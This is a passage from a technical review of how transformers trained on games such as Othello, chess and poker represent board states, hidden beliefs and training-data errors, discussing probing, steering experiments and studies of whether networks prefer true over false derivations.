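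The Lichess network's large advantage over whole games also looks smaller after accounting for game length and type of error. Its games against the random mover lasted about 50 moves after the opening on average, compared with 107 for Random-10M, presumably because it won quickly. Shorter games gave it fewer chances to fail. About half of the strongest adversary's successes against Random-10M came from the network wrongly predicting that the game had ended. These predictions break the rules, but they're different from misjudging where a piece can go.

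Whole-game results can be misleading. Training a network on Lichess games to give every legal move equal probability raised its share of legal moves from 99.85% to 99.98%, but its losses to the random mover rose from 10.7% to 91.4%. Because the network no longer played to win, its games ran towards 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, and beyond that length it suddenly became unreliable.

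The evidence doesn't support a general rule that random games are better. They do seem to help when the test involves strange positions, as in the taxi study, but researchers haven't established how much of that advantage comes from familiarity with the test. Balogh and Jelasity tested the Lichess network from random openings but didn't test the Random-10M network from human ones.

A fairer experiment would train identical networks on random, engine and human games, with the same number of tokens and passes, and repeat this at several sizes. It would then test every network on the same positions, taken from all three sources at matched points in the game. Each reply would be scored separately, so that a network couldn't appear to know the rules just because it won quickly. If random games teach the rules better, the network trained on them should make fewer illegal moves than the others,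 even in positions from human games. If familiarity matters more, each network should do best in positions from its own source.

Human games differ from random ones in both the positions they reach and the moves that follow, and the equal-probability objective could separate the effects of these two differences. Researchers could train one network on human positions with the moves people played, a second on the same positions with all legal moves equally likely, and a third on positions from random games with the same equal-probability targets. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of strategy, and comparing the second and third would isolate the effect of the positions. Even a network that clearly outperformed the others might not use the rules when learning a new task, and an inductive-bias test introduced in 2025 tries to measure whether a network uses them.

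### What human games cost and what they add

Researchers who use human games still have the state labels and the legal moves, but they don't know the best possible prediction. This matters most when they want to measure how much a network has left to learn. Balogh and Jelasity report a perplexity of 5.76 for Random-10M and 2.16 for Lichess-16M. Perplexity expresses prediction error as a number of equally likely options, so the Lichess network was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two. Nobody knows whether the best possible perplexity for the Lichess games is 2.1 or 1.5, so the reported figure doesn't show how much the network could still improve.

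Human games contain a second latent variable, the skill of the players. It doesn't appear in the game record, but it affects which moves are likely. Karvonen used Lichess's Elo ratings, which estimate strength from past results, to train a probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. To test whether the trained network used this information, he took the difference between its average activations in high-skill and low-skill games and added it to the activations during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

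Differences in player skill make the setting more like web text, where a model can predict better by working out who is writing and what they know. But the ground truth for skill is weaker than for the board. An Elo rating only estimates a player's strength, and may not match how they played in a particular game. Researchers who delete a pawn know exactly which moves should become legal or illegal, but nobody can say exactly how a player's move probabilities should change with 300 more rating points. Karvonen showed that his edit made the network win more often, but he couldn't check whether it now played like a stronger person.

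Engine games could restore some of this precision. Researchers could have an engine score each legal move, then pick one with probability proportional to exp(*v*/*T*), where *v* is the move's score and *T* controls how careless the play is. Play is nearly random when *T* is very high and almost always follows the engine's top-scoring move when *T* is close to zero. If researchers varied *T* from game to game and left it out of the record, it would act as a hidden skill level. They would know its true value and could calculate both the best possible prediction from the moves so far and exactly how the move probabilities should change when they edit it.

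## What happens when some training sequences are wrong?

Records of human games include weak moves, but those moves are still legal and accurately recorded. Web text contains false statements, and nothing in it marks which ones are false. Researchers can add errors to a toy setting, but the effect probably depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that a network can learn.

### Four kinds of error

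| Kind of error | In Othello records | On the web |
|---|---|---|
| Random token corruption | A random square replaces the one the player chose | Misprints, scanning errors |
| Independent mistakes | A player overlooks a flip and makes a plausible but illegal move | Misremembered dates, slips in arithmetic |
| One false rule | Everyone in a club believes that diagonal lines don't count | Widespread misconceptions, coordinated propaganda |
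| Sources of differing reliability | Some clubs keep careful records and others careless ones | An encyclopedia and a careless blog |

These kinds of error can overlap, since an unreliable source may make scattered mistakes or repeat one false rule. They differ in what a network could gain by modelling them. It can't predict a random misprint, so it can only reserve a little probability for every token, but a false rule is as predictable as the true one. When reliability varies by source, an error early in a sequence is evidence that more may follow.

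The evidence that errors in real text cluster in this way is thin. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used 2,913 news articles with labels for events that certainly happened and events that certainly didn't ("certain-false"). About 2.1% of the events were labelled certain-false. Both events had this label in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the rate expected by chance, which the team took as a sign that false assertions cluster. But labels of this type record how the article presents an event, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would count as certain-false, and the result may show only that denials cluster.

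### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared independent mistakes with false rules. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct step-by-step derivation and once with a wrong one.

For example, a correct derivation simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, the wrong derivation replaces one step with a plausible but incorrect result, such as 2x + 11, and the wrong derivation for the next problem contains an unrelated error. In the version with coherent errors, all the wrong derivations for a type of problem follow one false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong derivation ends in 2x + 5.

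Right and wrong derivations were equally common, so frequency alone would not lead a network to favour the right ones. Krestnikov trained GPT-2-style transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on each version.

The first version of his paper, from March 2026, relied on pair accuracy, the proportion of problems on which the network assigned a higher probability to the correct derivation than to one particular wrong derivation. Pair accuracy rose from 65% in the smallest network to 85% in the largest when the errors were random, but stayed between 44% and 51% when they were coherent.

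Krestnikov's explanation was that training favours whichever set of answers is easiest to compress. A network has to memorise random errors one by one, but it can store a false rule as compactly as a true one. A further experiment seemed to confirm this. When he used two false rules and chose between them at random for each problem, pair accuracy in the smallest network rose from 47% to 78%, and with ten rules it reached 88%.

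### Why pair accuracy misleads

Suppose the correct answer to a problem appears half the time, and two false answers each appear a quarter of the time. A network that just copies these frequencies assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its pair accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct answer a higher probability than a false one, is 100%. With only one false answer, the same network would assign 0.5 to each and score 50%, no better than chance. Adding a second false answer can therefore raise pair accuracy from 50% to 100% even if the network has no preference for truth.

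The revised paper instead compares the correct answer *c* with all the false answers *f*₁ to *f*ₙ that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(*c*) / [P(*c*) + P(*f*₁) + … + P(*f*ₙ)].

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the expected value for a network with no preference. If the data contain K wrong derivations for every correct one, a network that copies frequencies has a share of 1/(K + 1).

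Applying both measures to the smallest networks gives very different pictures:

| False rules | Pair accuracy | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The jump at two rules came from splitting the false answers, and the correct answer gained nothing.

For this reason, Krestnikov withdrew the claims that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system and that it appears at every network size. He also withdrew the claim that simpler false rules explain why networks score below chance on coherent errors, but because of a difference in length. The false derivations were about half a token shorter on average, and networks scored close to 50% on problems where both derivations were equally long.

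### What remains of the result

The next table shows the results for random errors in the original corpus and for both types of error in a second corpus, where each problem had only one derivation, either right or wrong.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, random errors (second corpus) | Share, coherent errors (second corpus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
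| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The network with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, nine points more than that answer's frequency in the training data. The smaller networks showed no preference for the correct answer on the original corpus. Poor arithmetic could explain this without a preference for errors, because it also spreads a network's probability over many wrong answers. In a related test, a network with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability, even though its training data contained no errors. On the second corpus, networks preferred the correct answer from 12 million parameters up, so the size at which this preference appears depends on the data.

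The networks did not favour the correct answer over the answers from the main coherent false rules at any size. Which answer they favoured depended on how often each rule was used in the training data. When 60% of the derivations followed the false rule, the smallest network favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it favoured the false answer in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there is only one false answer to compare.

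Random errors were less effective, even when they outnumbered correct derivations. With four wrong derivations for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter network gave the correct answer a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% expected if it had simply copied the training frequencies.

A separate experiment by Krestnikov, using false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, found one exception to the result for coherent rules. The rule with one constant is perfectly consistent, so the share should have been about 50%, but it was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and about 63% in the two smallest networks. Length can't explain this, because the right and wrong answers were almost equally long. So consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the true one, and nobody knows which other properties matter.

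### Larger networks and Wikipedia

Krestnikov then trained networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using the newer Qwen3 architecture, and tested them on problems absent from their training data. The share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a coherent rule. The preference didn't grow with model size over this range. On the same test, GPT-2-style networks never clearly exceeded 50% against random errors, even at 413 million parameters, so the architecture may matter too.

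These experiments also included errors that looked varied but were predictable. The false answer to a multiplication was the true product plus one of ten fixed offsets, determined by the last digit of one of the numbers. The share of the correct answer fell to about 43–45%.

The details of this result don't support the idea that the network preferred a learnable falsehood. In the 474-million-parameter network, the correct answer received about 43% of the probability, the false answer selected by the rule about a quarter, and other false answers about a third. A network that had fully learned the rule and copied frequencies would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the selected one. This network had learned the rule only partly, and the correct answer's lower share may reflect uncertainty about which answer was correct. Krestnikov couldn't check this because he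 had deleted the network weights and kept only ratios of probabilities.

The transfer test used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type, so "Paris" might become "Kumamoto". The other used consistent replacements across the corpus, so "France" always became "Japan". Pair accuracy was 69.5–71.5% for random replacement and 45.9–48.7% for consistent replacement.

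Only the second range is informative. A paragraph with eight random replacements has an enormous number of false versions, so a network that only reproduced the training frequencies would favor the correct version in nearly every comparison, and 71% is not evidence of a preference for truth. Krestnikov tried to calculate the correct version's share of the probability on paragraphs with one name, but there were still around 2,800 possible replacements, and even a network trained on unaltered text gave the correct version only 5.6%. Only the negative finding, that networks don't filter out a consistent falsehood, therefore carries over to natural text, and even this test barely controlled for length.

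The study is a single-author preprint, and its positive effect is less than ten percentage points. Krestnikov has published the code and data generators, so other researchers can try to reproduce the result.

### Can a network learn which sequences to trust?

In Krestnikov's main experiments, nothing earlier in a text indicated whether its derivation would be wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues instead studied sequences in which one error predicts another. Each sequence states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from the list of possible answers.

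Whether a sequence is truthful is a latent variable, and the first answer gives evidence about it. Suppose 80% of sequences are truthful, and each answer in the rest is drawn uniformly at random from 20 possible answers. A network that has learned the facts but doesn't use the first answer as evidence should give the correct second answer a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 81%. With that evidence, the probability should rise to about 98.8% if the first answer was right and fall to 1/20, or 5%, if it was wrong, since the sequence then can't be truthful.

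With a long list of answers, knowing whether the sequence is truthful reduces the average prediction error by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is a full bit when half the sequences are truthful, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. That small incentive was still enough for a one-layer transformer trained at ρ = 0.99 to learn to distinguish true sequences from false ones. It first memorised the facts, within about 1,000 batches, and then predicted the correct second answer even after a wrong first one. After around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones, and the network became less confident after a wrong answer.

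The vectors the network learned for a subject and its correct answer nearly cancel when added, while those for a mismatched pair leave a larger remainder. The network then rescales the total to a standard length. In a true sequence, this magnifies the signal for the next answer. In a false one, the signal stays small relative to the remainder. The probe worked only on activations taken after the rescaling.

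The team also checked pretrained models, giving Llama-3-8B statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer to the next statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding the average difference between the activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements.

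In saved training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, another web-trained model, recall of the facts rose early, and sensitivity to false context kept growing afterwards. But the change was gradual, and truth became easier to read while the model was still memorising facts. The researchers found no evidence that rescaling produced the separation, so the toy model's behaviour carried over but its mechanism apparently didn't. These checks also don't establish that clustered falsehoods in web text caused the behaviour. Establishing that would require retraining on altered data.

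"Truth" also has a narrow meaning here, since the true answer is the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. The false answers are random, whereas a real unreliable source may repeat the same falsehoods. Krestnikov's results suggest that a network could learn such repeated falsehoods as a second set of facts. A probe might then detect which source a statement comes from rather than whether the statement is true.

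### What a designer needs to record

Neither study shows how errors affect a model's representation of a changing state, such as a board. Krestnikov measured only outputs, and the latent variable in the other toy model stays fixed throughout a sequence. Neither study tested random token corruption. Researchers could test these effects by training Othello networks on each of the four kinds of error at the same overall rate, then probing their internal activations for the board state.

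To do so, they would have to save more than the training data. Suppose a game begins C5, C6, but a misprint turns the second move into C4. Both moves are legal, so the error isn't visible yet. White has captured D5 on the real board but D4 on the recorded one. If Black then plays D6, the record contains an illegal move, because D6 is legal only on the real board.

The designer therefore needs to log the clean sequence as well as the corrupted one. The simulator can then label both boards, and researchers can see which one a probe recovers before and after D6. The designer should also log where each corruption occurred, what kind it was and which source produced it. The kind matters because a misprint leaves the real board unchanged, whereas an illegal move that someone actually played changes it. For illegal moves, the simulator needs a rule for which discs to flip. The source label lets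 researchers probe for the source's reliability separately from the board.

With these records, the state labels survive intact. The best possible prediction becomes harder to calculate, because an ideal observer doesn't have the log and must average over everything that might have happened:

P(next token | record) = Σ P(*z* | record) × P(next token | record, *z*),

where *z* stands for a possible source or corruption.

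Suppose 90% of games follow the real rules and 10% come from the club that ignores diagonals. After C5, the real rules give White three equally likely replies, C4, C6 and E6. C6 captures along a diagonal, so the club's players choose only between C4 and E6. The best possible prediction for C6 is 0.9 × ⅓ = 30%, and for each of the others it is 0.9 × ⅓ + 0.1 × ½ = 35%. Each move then changes the probability that the game follows the real rules. If White plays C6, it rises from 90% to 100%. If White plays C4, it falls to 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. The correct result of an intervention also becomes a mixture, since the legal moves on an edited board depend on which rules apply.

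Random misprints are harder to average over than two sources. A 60-move record with one wrong token has 60 × 59 = 3,540 possible originals, before ruling out illegal games. With two wrong tokens, it has about 6.2 million. To compute the best possible prediction exactly, designers can allow at most one misprint per game or generate errors from a few sources with known rules.

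## What changes when part of the world is hidden?

An accurate list of Othello moves leads to exactly one board. When some information is hidden, even a fully accurate record can fit many different states of the world. A poker player sees the other players' bets but not their cards, and many different deals could have led to the same bets. Most text is closer to poker than to Othello. Someone who reads that Anna left a meeting early doesn't know whether she was ill, bored or late for a train, though the next paragraph may depend on the reason.

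A network trained on such data can't represent the true state, because the history doesn't determine it. At best, the network can compute the probability of each possible state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

The best possible prediction follows from it, by the same kind of sum as for records with errors. Exactly one state is true, so each possible state *z* contributes its next-token probability multiplied by its own probability given the history *h*:

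P(next token | *h*) = Σ P(next token | *z*, *h*) × P(*z* | *h*).

In ordinary Othello one board has probability 1, so the sum has a single term.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.2. After one head,

P(A | head) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

P(another head) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

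After one head, a network that gives another head a probability of 68% is predicting as well as it can. A probe that tries to name the coin after one toss will still be wrong 20% of the time, because nothing in the network can reveal when a head came from coin B. The probe's best possible accuracy is still 80% after two tosses, since a head and a tail cancel out, and rises to 89.6% after three. A score of 80% can therefore be the best possible here, even though a crude guess that ignores flips achieves about the same in Othello.

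Low probe accuracy therefore needn't mean a poor world model. Researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with an ideal observer's rather than with 100%, or train the probe to output the ideal observer's belief, in this case 0.8. A probe on a perfect network could do this exactly. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports both measures for a latent variable with eight states. The best probe predicted the true state 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer. Its R², the share of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs that it explained, was 0.49. A probe on a control model predicted the state better than chance despite a low R², so correct predictions of the state are also weak evidence that a network tracks beliefs.

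### Belief states in small transformers

Suppose that after each toss, someone secretly swaps the coins with probability 0.1. After one head, the probability that the next toss uses coin A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This setup is a simple hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each step.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used such processes to predict what they should find inside a network. They wrote the belief state as a row of probabilities, η. For each token *x*, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state. When *x* appears, the new belief is

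η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their main process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Applying the update repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The team calculated this fractal from the process alone, then trained a transformer on sequences the process generated. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three state probabilities reproduced the fractal.

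A flexible enough fit might produce a fractal from any data, so the researchers ran several checks. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other. The two can differ in a simpler process from the same paper, which cycles through 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives 0 and 1 equal probability. After the observer sees 1 and then 0, the two are again equally likely, but the observer now knows that the random bit can't come next. The next two digits therefore can't both be 0, whereas at the start the probability of this was one in six. A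 network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this information and predict worse one step later.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Its 36 belief states often share the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer, including the final one, contained the full pattern, and they recovered it only by combining the activations from all the layers.

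Even in Mess3, the transformer builds the belief in more than one step. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on distant tokens. The resulting fractal differs from the correct one, and the MLP then reshapes it to match.

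### Did the networks learn the beliefs, and do they use them?

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers that predicted almost as well as an ideal observer, and linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But the probes did not do reliably better on trained networks than on untrained ones, and a baseline that used only the last four tokens did at least as well. If beliefs depend mostly on recent tokens, a probe can compute them from any network that preserves those tokens. A high R² therefore needs to be compared with the results from untrained networks and from recent tokens alone. This doesn't overturn the Mess3 result, where the error of the fit fell during training.

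The 2024 experiments also included no interventions, but Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran some in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers on two processes that respond to each other's outputs, and linear probes recovered a separate belief about each process, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one process with a belief taken from another sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the one the new belief implied. Such edits worked less well for some other processes.

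Separate beliefs may also explain how a network could handle a larger world. Shai and colleagues had pointed out that a full belief state for a board game or a language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), the training data combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional latent space. One joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about ten. When the processes were not quite independent, networks still began with separate beliefs, which made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later.

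Poker hands are not independent either, because two players can't both hold the ace of spades. A network that represented the probabilities for each opponent's hand separately would not capture this constraint.

### Tests in web-trained models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six web-trained language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt, without further training. Once their predictions had settled, linear probes on their activations recovered beliefs about the hidden state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations carried more information about these beliefs than the true next-token probabilities did.

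The team also inserted a different belief into the activations for the last ten tokens. In the final third of the layers, this moved the models' predictions towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. However, part of any belief determines the next-token probabilities, and that part alone could explain the changed output. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well, which made the selection favourable. Even letter sequences without long-range structure gave surprisingly high R² values for most families, which fits the warning from *Markovian Circuit Tracing*.

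These results show that web-trained models can form something close to a belief state about an artificial process. It is much less clear whether they do so for ordinary prose. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like a belief triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In five of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also had a positive score when Levinson steered the model, and it seemed to track grammatical person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because nobody knows the true belief states for ordinary text.

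Card games offer a middle ground. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had web-trained models play a small poker game in which three players each hold one card from a deck of 20. Linear probes identified an opponent's card more accurately than the models did when asked, and beat a baseline that always guessed the most common card. But the changes in the probes' probabilities soon departed from those Bayes' rule requires. By the third turn, the correlation between the two was less than half its initial value. In one of the models, gpt-oss-20B, steering towards a stronger opposing card moved its play in the expected direction only about as often as expected by chance.

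### What the poker study found

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated games of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two private cards and all players share up to five face-up cards. The researchers generated more than two million six-player hands. The simulated players estimated their chances of winning, then bet according to randomly chosen styles that differed in their tendency to raise or bluff.

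The network used the GPT-2 design and had 87 million parameters. The team removed some tokens from each record, placed them later in the sequence after a special marker, and trained the network to predict only these tokens. This made the task closer to filling in blanks than to predicting every next move.

They first probed for hand rank, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. Hand rank isn't hidden, though, because the player's own cards and the shared ones determine it, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. A nonlinear probe might also compute the rank from activations that encode only the cards.

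The second target was equity, a player's estimated chance of winning. The researchers masked every private card except player one's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict equity estimates produced by simulations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates, which corresponds to about 35% of their variation. If the estimates already average over the opponents' possible cards, uncertainty about those cards doesn't explain the remaining variation, though noise in the simulations could account for some of it.

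Both signals were strongest in the early layers, and the equity signal weakened after layers 0 to 4. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information that doesn't help with prediction. But the simulated players bet according to equity, so knowing it should help predict their bets. A simpler explanation is that the early layers still hold the visible cards in nearly their original form, and the probe itself does much of the computation. By contrast, Karvonen's edits to a chess network worked best at the fifth of eight layers, as one would expect if the network needs several layers to work out the board position.

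The training method could contribute too. The last layer's output affects the loss only at positions where the network has to fill in a token. If the probes read other positions, keeping equity in that layer's output there would not have lowered the loss.

Probing an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello-GPT, would help separate these explanations, but Kamel and colleagues report no such control. Without one, we can't tell from the 98% and the 0.59 how much the network learned.

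Even a perfect equity probe would fall far short of a full belief state. Equity compresses all the possible deals into one number:

equity = Σ P(*z* | *h*) × P(win | *z*).

Suppose an opponent has either an unbeatable hand or a hopeless one, with equal probability. Player one's equity is 50%, the same as if every hand the opponent might hold gave player one an even chance. In the first case, the opponent is likely to raise with the strong hand and fold the weak one, so the two beliefs lead to different predictions despite the same equity. With six players and no shared cards yet, the five unseen hands can occur in about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways. If the simulation deals the opponents' cards at random, the equity estimates may not reflect the betting either. The paper's appendix proposes probing the odds on different opposing hands and editing them, which would be a much closer test of beliefs about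 hidden cards, but the reported experiments do neither.

### Exact beliefs or samples?

To find the correct belief in a card game, researchers need to know the players' strategies as well as the rules. If the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king. If the opponent always bets with the king and bets a third of the time with the jack, a bet raises the probability of the king to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × ⅓) = 75%. If the opponent bets with every card, the probability stays at 50%. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) accordingly updates its model of the hidden state whenever the strategy changes. With human players, researchers can't find the correct belief even from a complete record of the cards, because nobody knows how often each person would have bluffed.

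With simulated players, researchers can weight each possible deal by its starting probability multiplied by the probability of every observed action given that deal. The 20-card game with three players has only 19 × 18 = 342 possible pairs of opposing cards to weight. In hold'em, a single player has 1,326 possible hands, which is still manageable, but several opponents together have far too many combinations.

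In larger games, researchers can draw random deals and weight those instead. With 10,000 equally weighted samples, an estimate of a 30% probability will usually be within one percentage point of the true value. But in a long game, most random deals make the observed actions very unlikely, so a few samples may have nearly all the weight.

Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the types of their pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. The network was part of a program that beat the game's most decorated player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. A learned belief can be good enough to win with, but it's a poor standard for checking a probe, because if the two disagree, researchers can't tell which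 is wrong.

Exact beliefs are therefore better for testing whether a network represents uncertainty correctly, while sampled beliefs are better for testing whether the result still holds in a world too large to enumerate. Researchers can also run a sampling method on small games first, where they can measure its error against the exact beliefs.

### Othello with concealed moves

A version of Othello could cover both cases. The players would see the whole board and choose random legal moves as before, but the record would replace some moves with a token meaning "hidden". Only the network would lack information, so nobody would bluff and the probability of every move would remain known. Suppose Black opens with C5 and the record conceals White's reply:

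| White's hidden reply | Disc that turns white | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | D4 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 |
| C6 | D5 | C7, D6, E3, F4 |
| E6 | E5 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 |

Each of White's three possible replies has a probability of one third. The best possible prediction gives E3 a probability of ⅓ × ⅕ + ⅓ × ¼ = 15%. If Black then plays E3, White can't have played E6, and the probabilities become 56% for C6 and 44% for C4. If Black plays D6 instead, White must have played C6. A perfect probe could identify the hidden move only a third of the time before Black's move, and 80% of the time on average after it.

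This setting would also test whether a network tracks how the hidden squares depend on one another. Before Black moves, D4, D5 and E5 each have a one-third chance of being white, and exactly one of them is. A network that treated the three squares as independent would give a probability of (⅔)³, or about 30%, to the impossible case in which none is white. Probing one square at a time wouldn't reveal this mistake, so researchers would have to probe combinations of squares as well.

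The number of hidden moves controls the difficulty. With about ten legal moves per turn, three hidden moves allow roughly 1,000 histories and six allow roughly a million, before later moves rule some out. Researchers would keep the state labels and the full training data throughout. As long as the list of histories stayed manageable, they could also calculate exact predictions, including those for an edited belief. They could later hide moves from the players too, which would bring the game closer to Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a game with hidden pieces. According to *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets* (2024), many strong programs for that game average a chess engine's evaluations over the possible boards.

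The first experiment should compare a trained network with an untrained one and with a baseline that receives only the last few moves. It should also test whether the network tracks several possible boards or only the most likely one. After E3, a network that tracked only the board with C6 would give no probability to White moves that are legal only if the hidden reply was C4, whereas an ideal observer would give them some probability.

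## What changes when one model must learn several worlds?

In a single game, concealing a move leaves several boards possible. When a network trains on several games, even a complete record of moves can fit more than one board, because the same move can have different effects in different games. Web text has this problem too. Picking up the ball and running with it is a foul in football but not in rugby, and a short report may not make clear which sport it describes.

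Researchers can put several worlds into one training set in different ways:

| Design | What varies | What stays the same | A counterpart on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rule sets | The effects of a move | The board and the tokens | Reports of football and rugby |
| Several notations | The tokens for the moves | The rules | One event reported in English and French |
| Several tasks | The questions about the world | The world | A map, a timetable and a travel diary of one region |
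| Interacting worlds | Two states, which change within one sequence | The rule that links them | A story in which a company's collapse ends a marriage |

In the first three designs, the worlds, or views of a world, do not interact. Each sequence has one set of rules, one notation or one task, and its events do not change the state behind another sequence. When worlds do interact, a network has to track two states at once and work out how a change in one alters the other.

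### Two sets of rules for one board

*MetaOthello*, by Chawla, Hall and Lovato, trains networks on ordinary Othello and altered versions of it. In NoMidFlip, a move that traps three or more discs in a line turns over only the two at the ends. DelFlank differs much more from ordinary Othello. It starts from another position, lets players move to any empty square next to a disc of their own colour, and removes trapped discs from the board.

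Like Othello-GPT, the networks had eight layers and 512 numbers at each position. Some trained on 20 million random games of one kind, and others on 20 million games of each of two kinds. No label showed which kind of game a record came from.

Sometimes even an ideal observer couldn't tell. The opening C5, C4, E3, E6, C3, E2 is legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip. Its last move traps the black discs on E3, E4 and E5. All three turn white in Othello, but E4 stays black in NoMidFlip, which changes Black's options:

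| Black's next move | Othello | NoMidFlip | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D6, F2, F5, F6, F7 | 1/6 each | 1/8 each | 14.6% each |
| F4 | 1/6 | illegal | 8.3% |
| C6, E1, E7 | illegal | 1/8 each | 6.25% each |

The last column is a plain average because the two games are still equally likely. They had the same legal moves at every earlier step, so the opening is no evidence for either. In general, if *n*ᵢ is the number of legal moves that game *g* allowed at step *i*, the probability of the game after a sequence *s* of *k* moves is

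P(*g* | *s*) ∝ P(*g*) × 1/(*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ),

or zero if any of the moves was illegal in *g*. Mixing games therefore costs no ground truth, as long as the designer knows every rule set and how common each one is.

The team compared the networks with this ideal using a score that is 1 for the best possible prediction and 0 for a uniform guess:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U).

Here P is the best possible prediction, Q is the network's prediction, U is the uniform guess, and D(P‖Q) is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all moves. On Othello, a network trained only on that game scored 0.995, and one also trained on NoMidFlip scored 0.991. The other mixed networks had equally small drops in score.

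The team tested whether a network trained on two games represents their boards separately. They trained a linear probe on each game to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, then used one game's probe to edit the network's board representation during the other game. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as effectively as edits made with the matching probe.

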